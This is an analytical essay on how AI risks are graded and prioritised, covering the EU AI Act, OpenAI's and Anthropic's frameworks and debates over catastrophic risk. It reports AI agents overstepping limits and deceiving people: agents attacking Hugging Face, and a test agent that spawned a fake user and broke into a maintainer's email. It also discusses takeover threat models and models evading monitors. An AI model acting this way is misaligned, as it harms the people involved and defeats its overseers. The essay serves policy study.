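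The psychological harm also has no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues call this a *standing condition*. An alarm would sound either constantly or never, depending on whether the harm counts as an emergency. They suggest copying banks, which expect some losses from fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. This would need agreed categories of harm and a steady supply of data that only the developers hold. A baseline taken from today's figures could also make the existing amount of harm look acceptable.

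Grading incidents usually starts after someone has suffered, a drawback that better criteria can reduce but not remove. Gomez and colleagues find that most reporting duties under both the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply only after actual harm. A developer may know that thieves have taken a model's weights but never learn what they did with them, while a hospital may see the victims without knowing that AI played a part. Developers are the first to see most dangers and have the least reason to report them. The EU's code of practice goes further than the Act by requiring companies that sign it to report stolen weights too.

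### Grading uses

The AI Act mainly grades what people use an AI system for. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules on high-risk systems and added a ban on apps that make fake nude images of people.

| Tier | Examples | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring, reading workers' emotions | A ban, with some exceptions | February 2025; December 2026 for nude-image apps |
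| High-risk uses | Hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, face recognition by police | Risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy | 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) |
| High-risk products | AI safety parts in lifts or toys | The same, alongside ordinary product checks | 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) |
| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Mostly August 2026 |
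| Minimal | Spam filters | None specific to the tier | None |

A company can argue that its system does not belong in the high-risk tier because the system does only a narrow or preparatory task within a high-risk use. It can't do this if the system profiles people.

Article 7 lets the European Commission add uses to the high-risk list without a new law. The new use must fall within one of the eight areas already on the list, such as employment or policing. It must also threaten health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as the uses already there. To decide this, the Commission considers eleven factors:

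- the system's purpose, how widely people use it, what data it processes, and how far it acts without a person able to overrule it;
- whether it has already done harm or caused serious concern, how intense the harm could be, and how many people or which groups it could affect;
- whether people can opt out, whether they are in a weak position compared with the user, and how easily someone can correct the outcome;
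- how large and likely the benefits are, and whether existing law already offers protection and redress.

These factors include gravity, scale and reversibility, but the Act gives them no weights. Reversibility can hardly ever distinguish one candidate for the list from another, because every candidate has to threaten health, safety or fundamental rights, and under Article 7 damage to any of those never counts as easily reversible. That rule does stop companies from excusing a wrongful decision on the grounds that the victim can appeal.

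The restriction to eight areas matters more because the Commission can't use Article 7 for a new danger outside them. Legislators have to change the Act instead, as they did for the nude-image apps.

General-purpose models leave a larger gap because they have no single intended use. The same model can write a job application or malware, and criminals will not declare their uses to a regulator. European legislators therefore added separate duties for the models themselves. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", a status the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The amount of computation used in training only roughly indicates what a model can do.

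China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national committee on cybersecurity standards published in September 2025, mixes the two approaches. It grades risk by the setting in which people use a system, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. A credit-scoring system's grade could therefore rise as more banks adopt it, whereas the EU's list treats it as high-risk however many banks use it. But the framework offers principles rather than a formula, so two assessors could combine the factors differently.

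### Grading abilities

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, proposed a points system in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025). An AI system gets one point for each of three properties it has to a high degree. *Autonomy* means operational autonomy, or working without much human oversight. *Generality* means working across many tasks, including ones the system was not specifically trained for. *Intelligence* means matching human experts at what the system does best, or across a broad range of tasks if the system is general.

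| Risk tier | What puts a system there | Before training | Before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities |
| RT2 | Strong in two | Registration | Official approval of a numerical limit on the risk of major harm |
| RT3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety plan | Mathematical proof that the system meets its specifications and stays controllable |
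| RT4 | More than 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ a second in use | Ban | Ban |

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human, is in RT1 because it is neither general nor autonomous. OpenAI's o3 was in RT2 because it was general and worked at an expert level. The ban in RT4 would last until countries agreed to lift it.

The count is easy to apply, but it makes the three properties interchangeable and leaves out what a system is good at. A program that designed deadly viruses with great skill and did nothing else would be in the same tier as AlphaFold. The highest requirements may also be impossible to meet. Agents that work alone for hours at an expert level on many kinds of task would now be in RT3, where the developer must prove that the agents will never resist being turned off. The Future of Life Institute expects AI to help write such proofs. AI has become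 very good at proofs, but someone must first define "resist" in mathematical terms for a system that works in the open world.

OpenAI grades particular dangerous abilities instead. Its Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers for each of three kinds of risk, which the table condenses.

| Tier | Cyberattacks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
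| 1 | Offers no more than public sources do, or helps with attacks that use known methods | Gives little more than a search engine would, or some minor help to experts | Completes complex tasks below expert level, and deceives only when testers push it to |
| 2 | Lets small groups attack on a larger scale, for instance by automating whole attacks on fairly well-defended targets | Helps a novice with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon | Does long tasks about as well as an expert, and can reliably escape detection in many kinds of test |
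| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new attacks from a general instruction | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological one from start to finish without people | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects, while monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading human control |

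For Tier 2 weapons, OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. A fixed date is sensible because, if a company compared each new model only with the previous one, every release could seem to add little danger even as the total became enormous.

The tiers also depend on what the tests can establish. OpenAI says some of its tests can rule out a new tier but can't prove that a model has reached it. It says it has moved models up as a precaution when it could not rule the tier out. The loss-of-control tiers are harder to test for, because a model that can reliably escape detection might also escape detection in the test that would put it in Tier 2. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for risks from AI that improves itself.

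### What became of Anthropic's levels

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has the longest experience of grading model capabilities. It published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, with AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. If a model became capable enough to reach a level, the company had to introduce matching safeguards. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, the company had also implied that it would stop developing and releasing models if it could not put the safeguards in place.

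Anthropic soon changed what a level described. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an ASL at first referred to both a model and its safeguards. From October 2024 it referred only to the safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determined when a model needed them. In March 2025 the company also dropped its promise to have tests for the next level ready by the time it built models at the current one, explaining that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might be close to the threshold for biology and far from the one for AI research, so a single level for the whole model made little sense.

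In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. The company later explained that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model could help people with basic scientific training to make weapons, though it had not shown that the model could do so.

The tests became less informative as the models improved. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not argue strongly that the risk was low. It also lacked a strong argument that the risk was high, because passing these tests doesn't show that a model can help someone produce a weapon. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Anthropic calls this uncertainty about risk the "zone of ambiguity".

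The threshold for AI research was similarly hard to apply. A model would meet it if it could fully replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company decided on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could not, but admitted that the assessment was more subjective than it would have liked.

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. It now uses the ASLs only as names for protections that already exist. The company found a fixed list of controls too rigid for more capable models, so the policy instead describes the argument a developer should be able to make, such as a strong case that its model will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic recommends this approach to the whole industry, but promises to follow it alone only if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model. Otherwise it commits to less, including a public risk report every three to six months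 and protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic's main reason was that a company that stopped alone might fall behind less careful ones. Williams and Freund give a second reason, which is that the old levels gave Anthropic an incentive to decide that its model had not reached a high level, because reaching one would have meant very expensive safeguards or even a pause. They were unhappy about the loss of the pause commitment but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company might not keep. Their point about incentives also applies to the new policy, because Anthropic still mostly judges its own models.

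Rewording the thresholds has not made them easy to apply. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the one for automated research twice more. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. If the effective scale of AI training would normally grow ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means growth of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. But the second condition is not met if automation greatly speeds up research while something else, such as a shortage of chips, keeps the overall pace constant. Under that condition, whether a model crosses a capability threshold depends partly on factors other than its capabilities.

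The ratings in the risk reports instead measure the danger that remains after safeguards. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for catastrophic harm from misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after companies disclosed incidents during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was also less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

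The August report also raised Anthropic's February rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". The models were no more capable than before, but Anthropic had discovered a gap in its safeguards. For eleven months, contractors had held 133 million conversations with its models without the filters that block help with biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A rating of remaining danger is closer to what the public wants to know than a rating of ability, but its accuracy depends on how well the company knows its own safeguards.

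Outsiders can check some of this. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. This doesn't mean the risk was high, but it shows why a one-word grade should be published with the reasons for it.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, takes such thresholds seriously but no longer literally. He expects a company to move a threshold if its model crosses it harmlessly, and to act on an obvious danger even if the model has crossed no threshold. That may often produce better decisions than a rigid rule would, but outsiders can check whether a company followed a rule much more easily than they can check its judgement. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that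 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up. The current policy lets the company pause whenever it sees fit, so it no longer needs a threshold to trigger a pause or a decision to resume.

### Why OpenAI stopped grading persuasion

A company also has to choose which abilities to grade, and that choice affects which models it can release. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in April 2025. It had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*), so a "high" score for persuasion would have blocked a model's release.

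An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that it was reasonable to rely instead on the company's usage rules, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying. Persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than a weapon. It is also often useful. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with a chatbot could lead people to question conspiracy theories, and the same skill could presumably spread them.

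Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutions, objected that OpenAI had ignored context in making the decision, because persuasion may be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. She is probably right about the danger, but her objection also supports part of OpenAI's case. If the harm depends so much on the audience, a test of the model alone will not measure it well.

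Watching for violations after release can also miss influence operations. Gomez and colleagues found that intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors had uncovered the Russian operations in their test, while data from AI companies had not. Even complete data from every developer would not have been enough. Someone who reads a single request for a news article can't tell that it will appear on a fake newspaper's website. OpenAI had good reasons to distrust its persuasion tests, but weaker reasons to think that monitoring could replace them. It could have kept testing and publishing the results without tying them to a release decision, which would at least have shown whether its models were becoming more persuasive.

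### The four cases under each kind of grading

The table applies these systems to the four invented cases. The first column of grades assumes that Cases 2 and 3 cross a border, for example because the criminals live abroad.

| Case | Incident framework | EU AI Act | OpenAI's tiers | Future of Life Institute's tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. False match | Discard | High-risk use | None | RT1 |
| 2. Voice fraud | Escalate | Transparency duties | None | RT1 |
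| 3. Blackout | Escalate | No tier for the attack, but possibly strict duties for the model | At least Tier 1 for cyberattacks | RT2, or RT3 for an autonomous agent |
| 4. Slow handover | Never enters | Many of the systems are high-risk, but the handover has no grade | None | RT1 or RT2 for most of the systems, but no grade for the handover |

Grading by use works best for the false match. The AI Act will forbid police to make a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on a face-recognition match. An officer who followed that rule would have looked for other evidence before making the arrest. OpenAI's tiers do not cover the case, and a more capable program might have avoided the mistake.

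The incident framework deals well with the voice fraud's 50,000 separate thefts. Its fourth criterion groups crimes with a shared cause, so the thefts count as one severe harm however an editor files them. But the framework applies only after the victims have lost their money. The AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to label them, which criminals will not do. Capability tiers leave the fraud out because copying a voice needs no new or remarkable ability, and the harm comes from how cheap and common the tools have become.

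Grading abilities gives the earliest warning of the blackout, since a developer can find out that a model writes dangerous malware before any criminal uses it. This works only if the developer grades that ability. Anthropic tests its models for hacking skills, but its policy has no threshold for them, which thezvi finds odd. If criminals caused the blackout with a model in Tier 1, it would also help OpenAI correct its grades, since the tests might have missed something or the tier might cover too much.

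The AI Act comes closest to addressing the slow handover, because its high-risk list includes hiring, lending and public benefits. It also requires companies to register many high-risk systems in an EU database. Officials could use the database to estimate how far a sector depends on AI, but the Act doesn't set a level at which that dependence becomes too great.

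## How to weigh certain harms now against a chance of catastrophe

An official with a fixed budget could pay for stricter checks on face-recognition matches, so that fewer innocent people go to jail (Case 1). The same money could help courts and banks keep staff who can work without AI, in case the slow handover (Case 4) would otherwise become permanent. False matches certainly happen but do a small amount of harm, while the handover may never happen but could affect everyone. People who disagree about this choice often agree about what AI does today but differ over how to count people who don't exist yet, how to act on a guess, and whether a bad enough outcome can outweigh any amount of doubt.

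### The case for putting catastrophe first

The argument for putting catastrophe first has four premises:

1. An existential catastrophe would be a vastly greater loss than any harm AI has done so far.
2. Nobody could learn from it afterwards.
3. The chance of one is not negligible.
4. People can reduce that chance.

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) gives the best-known calculation behind the first premise. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10¹⁶ people could live in the future, over a million times as many as are alive now. Lowering the chance of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average.

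Many people think that someone who is never born loses nothing. On their view, extinction is bad mainly for the 8 billion people alive when it happens. Extinction would still kill 40 million times as many people as the blackout (Case 3), so the premise holds, but the loss is no longer astronomical.

David Thorstad raises a less obvious problem in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). If humanity faced, say, a one-in-six chance of extinction every century, it would survive five more centuries on average, and removing this century's risk would raise the average only to six. Bostrom's enormous figure therefore requires later centuries to be much safer than this one. Ord thinks they could be, if humanity gets through its present dangerous period, but that is a prediction about a very distant future.

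The second premise is true of extinction by definition, but it does not cover most disasters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses "catastrophic" for harms that affect about a tenth of humanity and still allow recovery, and the survivors could learn a great deal. People can also learn from small failures before a large one. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations trust a system with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. They imagine a robot that steals paperclips when told to fetch them as quickly as possible. Its owners would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory.

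This works for clumsy systems, but a model that can tell when someone is testing it might behave well only until it has real power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem and point out that better AI also helps people detect it, though whether detection will keep up is still an open empirical question.

The evidence for the third premise is mostly expert judgement. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at one in ten. Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI on people's ratings of its answers and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave more urgent estimates in November 2026, speaking as a private citizen. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto he called the risk of an AI takeover within three years high, and "something like a coin flip" if development continues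 as fast as possible. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his estimate for the next year alone as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at the lectures that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

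Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and running the world, with people unable to stop them. He thinks many people would probably die, though not necessarily everyone. His figures also concern machines with their own goals, at least in the limited sense that training gave them goals nobody chose.

The evidence is weaker for AI without such ends. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, assumes that nobody builds an insatiable agent such as a paperclip maximizer. He argues that cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and other harms could still interact until they destroyed humanity's potential. He gives no probability, and compares his work to that of NASA engineers, who study any failure plausible enough to explore without first proving that it will happen. That is a good reason to study the danger, but ranking it first requires a defensible estimate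 of its probability. The 272 experts in the Delphi study gave estimates, but for a much more loosely defined catastrophe.

On the fourth premise, Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can prevent theft, which he thinks would take months, possibly a year. An essay in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) calls for an international ban on more powerful AI and describes all other efforts at resilience as "meaningless if humanity goes extinct". That dismissal goes too far, because protecting hospitals from hackers helps patients in every year humanity survives and also removes one way for a catastrophe to start.

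Narayanan and Kapoor object that some preventive measures would backfire. If governments let only a few companies build powerful AI, many services will depend on the same models, so one flaw or theft will do more damage, and fewer outsiders will be able to study the dangers. But their own advice could backfire too, because they favour open models and wide access for defenders, which they admit could make a superintelligent system harder to control. The fourth premise is most likely to hold for measures that both sides support, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and better defences for power grids.

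### The case for putting present harms first

On the opposing side, the neuroscientist Blake Richards and three colleagues, one of them a vice president at Google, argue that preventing the suffering that existing technology is known to cause should come first (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Noema magazine). Remedies for known harms also tend to be easier to check. For example, a police force can count its wrongful arrests before and after it starts requiring a second piece of evidence for an arrest, but a government that tried to lower the chance of a permanent handover from 3% to 2% could never find out whether it had succeeded.

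That is a strong reason to adopt cheap, proven remedies at once, but it doesn't show that the harms they prevent are the largest. A homeowner with a leaking roof is still right to insure the house against a fire that will probably never happen.

Present victims also have claims that do not depend on any ranking. The police wronged the prisoner in Case 1 and owe that person compensation and a cleared record. They can't refuse by arguing that the money would do more good preventing a catastrophe, just as a debtor can't refuse to repay a loan because a charity needs the money more. But this duty falls on those who caused the harm, so it does not determine how an unrelated agency should spend its prevention budget.

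Arguments about catastrophe once focused mainly on harm to future generations, so it was natural to contrast them with people who need help today. If Christiano's timing is even roughly right, nearly all the people a takeover would harm in the next three years are already alive, and they too have a claim to protection now.

### Checkpoints and normal technology

Richards and colleagues also argue that people would see extinction by AI coming. To do without humans, a system would first need mines, power stations, chip factories and shipping that ran without them. It could kill on a large scale if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but governments would have to build such weapons and hand over control. People would also have to build its data centres. They could intervene at each of these steps. Until the supply chain could run without people, a superintelligent system would depend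 on them and have a reason to keep them alive.

Some of their other arguments relied on weaknesses of GPT-4-era models and are out of date. The checkpoints do not rely on these weaknesses, but they cover only one route to catastrophe, in which AI eliminates people and continues without them. If terrorists use AI to design a pathogen, it does not matter whether the AI can maintain its own data centres afterwards. In a takeover, people could keep running the mines and power stations under the direction of AI systems. In the slow handover, people willingly let AI pass every checkpoint because each step saves money. The checkpoints are therefore useful things to watch for, provided someone decides beforehand what to do when AI reaches one.

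Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader argument, which they call "AI as normal technology", that a long chain of events separates a new ability from its effects on society. Companies must build products, change how their staff work and satisfy regulators. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so society has many chances to shape both. Narayanan and Kapoor still consider AI important, and compare it to the Industrial Revolution.

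If Narayanan and Kapoor are right in *AI as Normal Technology*, the most important dangers come from people who use AI in their own interests. They list inequality, mass surveillance, job losses and the decline of the free press, and rank such harms far above catastrophic misalignment. A ranking that puts present harms first can therefore still give priority to large harms. On their view, the early, still reversible years of the slow handover could rank near the top, although they doubt that such harms would become existential.

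The argument from slow adoption does not apply to criminals. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that attackers need not wait for any organisation to adopt AI, and that hospitals, schools and power grids are at real risk, so the blackout is a serious danger on their view too. They would strengthen the grid's defences before restricting models, because they expect restrictions to delay attackers by only a few months.

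OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, not while serving customers, which counts against the claim that risks arise at deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving agents a route to the internet is a form of deployment, and that controls belong there. But the delays that protect society when a bank adopts new software did not protect Hugging Face.

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Others think such a discontinuity is close. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, had earlier expected superintelligence to take most of a decade, but now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by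 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that many limits on AI's power, such as laws and physical bottlenecks, lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving itself. This is the main factual dispute between the two sides, and the next few years should provide much better evidence on it.

### Fanaticism

The last objection to putting catastrophe first is that huge stakes can justify almost anything. Richards and colleagues compare the argument to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God's existence is. If a loss is infinite, multiplying it by any probability above zero still gives infinity, which outweighs any ordinary harm.

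Ranking by expected loss has a problem even when losses are finite, because it is what philosophers call *fanatical*. Under such a ranking, for any certain harm and any probability above zero, some loss is large enough that avoiding that chance of it matters more than avoiding the certain harm. The table compares three chances of extinction, first counting only the 8 billion people alive today and then adding the 10¹⁶ possible future people in Bostrom's calculation.

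| Chance of extinction | Average deaths, living people only | Average lives lost, with future people |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 8 | 10 million |
| One in a million | 8,000 | 10 billion |
| One in ten | 800 million | 1 million billion |

The blackout's expected toll is 10 deaths a year. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction in the same year ranks below the blackout if only living people count, but a million times higher if future people count too. The case for acting on the extinction risk first then depends entirely on a guess about the next billion years, multiplied by a probability too small for anyone to check. Someone could use this reasoning to justify neglecting everyone harmed now by describing a bad enough future.

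If the chance of a takeover is 10%, the average is 800 million deaths, far more than the blackout's 10, even without counting future people. If a takeover had only an even chance of killing anyone, and then killed a tenth of humanity, the average would still be 40 million. Taking a 10% risk of catastrophe seriously is no more fanatical than refusing to board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing.

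Ignoring very small probabilities is the obvious way to avoid fanaticism, but it has the same weakness as a risk matrix, because people can make a danger disappear by dividing it into enough small ones. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested treating any probability below one in 10,000 as zero, because that was roughly a healthy middle-aged man's chance of dying within a day, which such men don't worry about.

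Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe a deeper problem in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024). Suppose a rescuer can either save a million people for certain or take a 99% chance of saving ten million. Most people would take the gamble. The rescuer could then cut the remaining chance by another 1% in return for saving ten times as many people, and so on. Each trade looks good, yet after about 2,100 of them the chance of saving anyone is below one in a billion. The ways to avoid this result are as unattractive as they were for Norcross's chain from deaths to headaches. The rescuer must either refuse a trade that looks just as good as the one before or deny that a series of improvements always leads to something better.

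The last trades could not arise in practice, because they would require more people than there are atoms in the universe. The paradox is therefore a better objection to a general theory of value than to any particular decision about AI.

Fanaticism can also be a problem when the risk is large, because an official has to rank actions, and a single action may barely change the risk. A treaty that lowered the chance of extinction from 10% to 9% would save 80 million living people on average. A small grant might lower it by one in a billion, which would save 8 on average. But nobody could tell whether the grant would lower the risk that much, have no effect, or raise it slightly by helping a careless company. The same is true of Bostrom's reduction of a millionth of a percentage point. Claims about very small reductions therefore deserve much more suspicion than claims about large risks.

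A one-in-ten risk also does not justify every measure. Richards and colleagues ask why people who believe in the danger do not call for bombing data centres. One answer is that bombing them could start a war between nuclear powers, which might make a catastrophe more likely. Richards and colleagues also suspect that most AI researchers would reject stopping AI research or controlling it like nuclear weapons, and they take this as a sign that researchers do not really believe in the danger. That inference is weaker now that a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board is calling for a halt to part of the work.

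Narayanan and Kapoor's political objection applies even when the probability of catastrophe is high. They consider a government measure extraordinary if it acts on harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who would not do the harm themselves, or bypasses the normal democratic process. The more of these features a measure has, they argue, the stronger its justification must be. A rule that stops a company from publishing a useful model because criminals might misuse it has at least the first two. This is a good reason to prefer laws to emergency orders, but a large enough danger could still justify an extraordinary measure.

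### A low chance and an unknown one

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept that a 10% chance of extinction over a few decades would obviously make AI a top priority. They deny that anyone can justify such a number. They know of only three ways to defend a probability to a sceptic:

- *Induction* uses past cases, as a car insurer does. Humanity has never faced anything close enough to superintelligent AI to serve as a guide.
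- *Deduction* uses a reliable model of how something works. Astronomers have one for asteroids, but nobody has one for technological progress and politics.
- *Subjective judgement* relies on the forecaster, and forecasters disagree enormously. In a months-long tournament held in 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median among expert forecasters was 0.38%.

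A good record can be a reason to trust a forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor show that it is weak evidence of how well the forecaster predicts rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two predicted different events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scored higher under one widely used scoring rule.

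That figure overstates the difficulty. If both forecasters predicted the same events, roughly 100,000 events would be enough, and if every event had a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. People could therefore find out who is good at predicting rare events in general, but not whether that skill carries over to superintelligent AI. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) does not fully answer this objection. Its author, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies that numerical forecasts make people accountable by showing who predicts AI progress well. But someone can predict progress well and still be wrong about whether it ends in disaster.

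A risk that can't be estimated reliably isn't necessarily low. Astronomers have looked for large asteroids and know roughly how rare impacts are, so they can say that the chance of one this century is low, whereas the chance of a permanent handover to AI is unknown. Richards and colleagues blur this difference when they point out that society spends little on deflecting asteroids and suggest treating extinction by AI similarly.

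In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that research might settle it. Their example is the asteroid 2024 YR4, whose roughly 2% chance of hitting Earth disappeared with further observations. The example supports doing research, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero in the meantime, and the astronomers didn't treat it that way. An official who is 90% sure that the true risk is zero, and thinks it would otherwise be 10%, should plan for a 1% chance.

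The same applies when experts disagree. An official who gave equal weight to the 0.25% and the 12% would plan for about 6%, because the high estimate dominates the average. For the same reason, it is hard to justify a risk estimate as low as one in a billion for a new technology. *Probing the Improbable* (2010), by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, explains why. Suppose a careful argument puts a risk at one in a billion, but has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a mistake, in which case the risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake.

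This reasoning needs a limit, or it would require treating every frightening story as a serious risk. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether anyone would prepare for an alien landing because two people gave it an 80% chance. AI differs from the alien case because there is evidence that parts of the feared process already happen. Data on past deaths can't provide that evidence. titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that those data would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but only for today's technology.

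Observed behaviour is more relevant, and we have such evidence about AI but not about aliens. Field reports that Christiano described a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a task. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code, and it broke into the maintainer's email. The test shows that an agent can treat people as obstacles and deceive them without being told to, though it doesn't show that AI will take over.

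Refusing to estimate the chance of catastrophe is not neutral either, because a government that takes no precautions acts as if the chance were low. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend *robust* policies, which help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. This is good advice when such policies are available, but it does not help an official decide whether to allow the publication of a powerful model's weights, since either choice could be a mistake depending on which view of the future is right.

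### Do later harms count for less?

Economists usually *discount* future costs and benefits, so that they count for less the further away they are. At 3% a year, a harm in 20 years counts 55% as much as the same harm today, and a harm in 100 years counts 5% as much. A harm in 500 years counts less than one two-millionth as much.

Discounting makes sense for money, because a dollar invested now will be worth more later and richer descendants would miss it less. Neither reason shows that a person's death matters less because it happens in 2126. In 1928, the economist Frank Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments merely because they are later "ethically indefensible," and most philosophers agree with him.

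A better reason to discount future losses is that humanity may die out before they occur. The Stern Review, a British government report on climate change published in 2006, used a rate of 0.1% a year mainly to allow for this chance. An endless series of equal yearly losses, discounted at a yearly rate *r*, adds up to about 1 ÷ *r* years' worth, which is 1,000 years at 0.1% and 33 years at 3%. At these rates, a billion future years count for about a thousand at most, which greatly weakens Bostrom's calculation. Discounting barely affects Christiano's warning, because even at 3%, a takeover three years from now still counts for 92% of one today.

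Discounting for time and adjusting for probability are separate steps, and an assessor who mixes them may count the same uncertainty twice. If the estimate of a future harm already allows for the chance that humanity will die out before it occurs, discounting it again for that reason makes the estimate too small.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

The four cases can show how much each assumption matters. Suppose a week of wrongful imprisonment is as bad as losing $1 million and a death is as bad as losing $13 million. The average loss is then $380 million a year from the blackout, counting both money and deaths, $135 million from the voice fraud (Case 2) and $1 million from one false match. Suppose also that this year's decisions carry a 1% chance of leading, twenty years later, to a permanent worldwide handover, and that losing all say in how society works is as bad for each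 of 8 billion people as losing $10,000. The handover's expected loss is then $800 billion. The dollar values assigned to these harms and the 1% are invented. Each row below changes only one assumption.

| What changes | Fact or value? | Ranking, worst first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | Handover, blackout, fraud, false match |
| The chance of the handover is one in a billion | Fact | Blackout, fraud, false match, handover |
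| Nothing anyone does can lower the chance of the handover | Fact | Blackout, fraud, false match, with the handover last as a use of money |
| People not yet born count too | Value | No change |
| Later harms count for 3% less each year | Value | No change |
| A comfortable life without influence is no loss | Value | Blackout, fraud, false match, handover |
| Harms already happening come first | Value | Fraud, false match, handover, blackout |
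| Only the worst loss to any one person counts, however likely it is | Value | Blackout, false match, handover, fraud |

The starting order does not depend on the exact figures for the handover. If each person's loss is worth $10,000, the handover ranks above the blackout unless the chance of a handover is below about one in 200,000. If that chance is 1%, the handover ranks above the blackout even if each person's loss is worth only $5. Someone who refuses to add up trivial losses would reject this last calculation, just as they would reject adding up the losses in the version of the fraud that took $3 from each victim.

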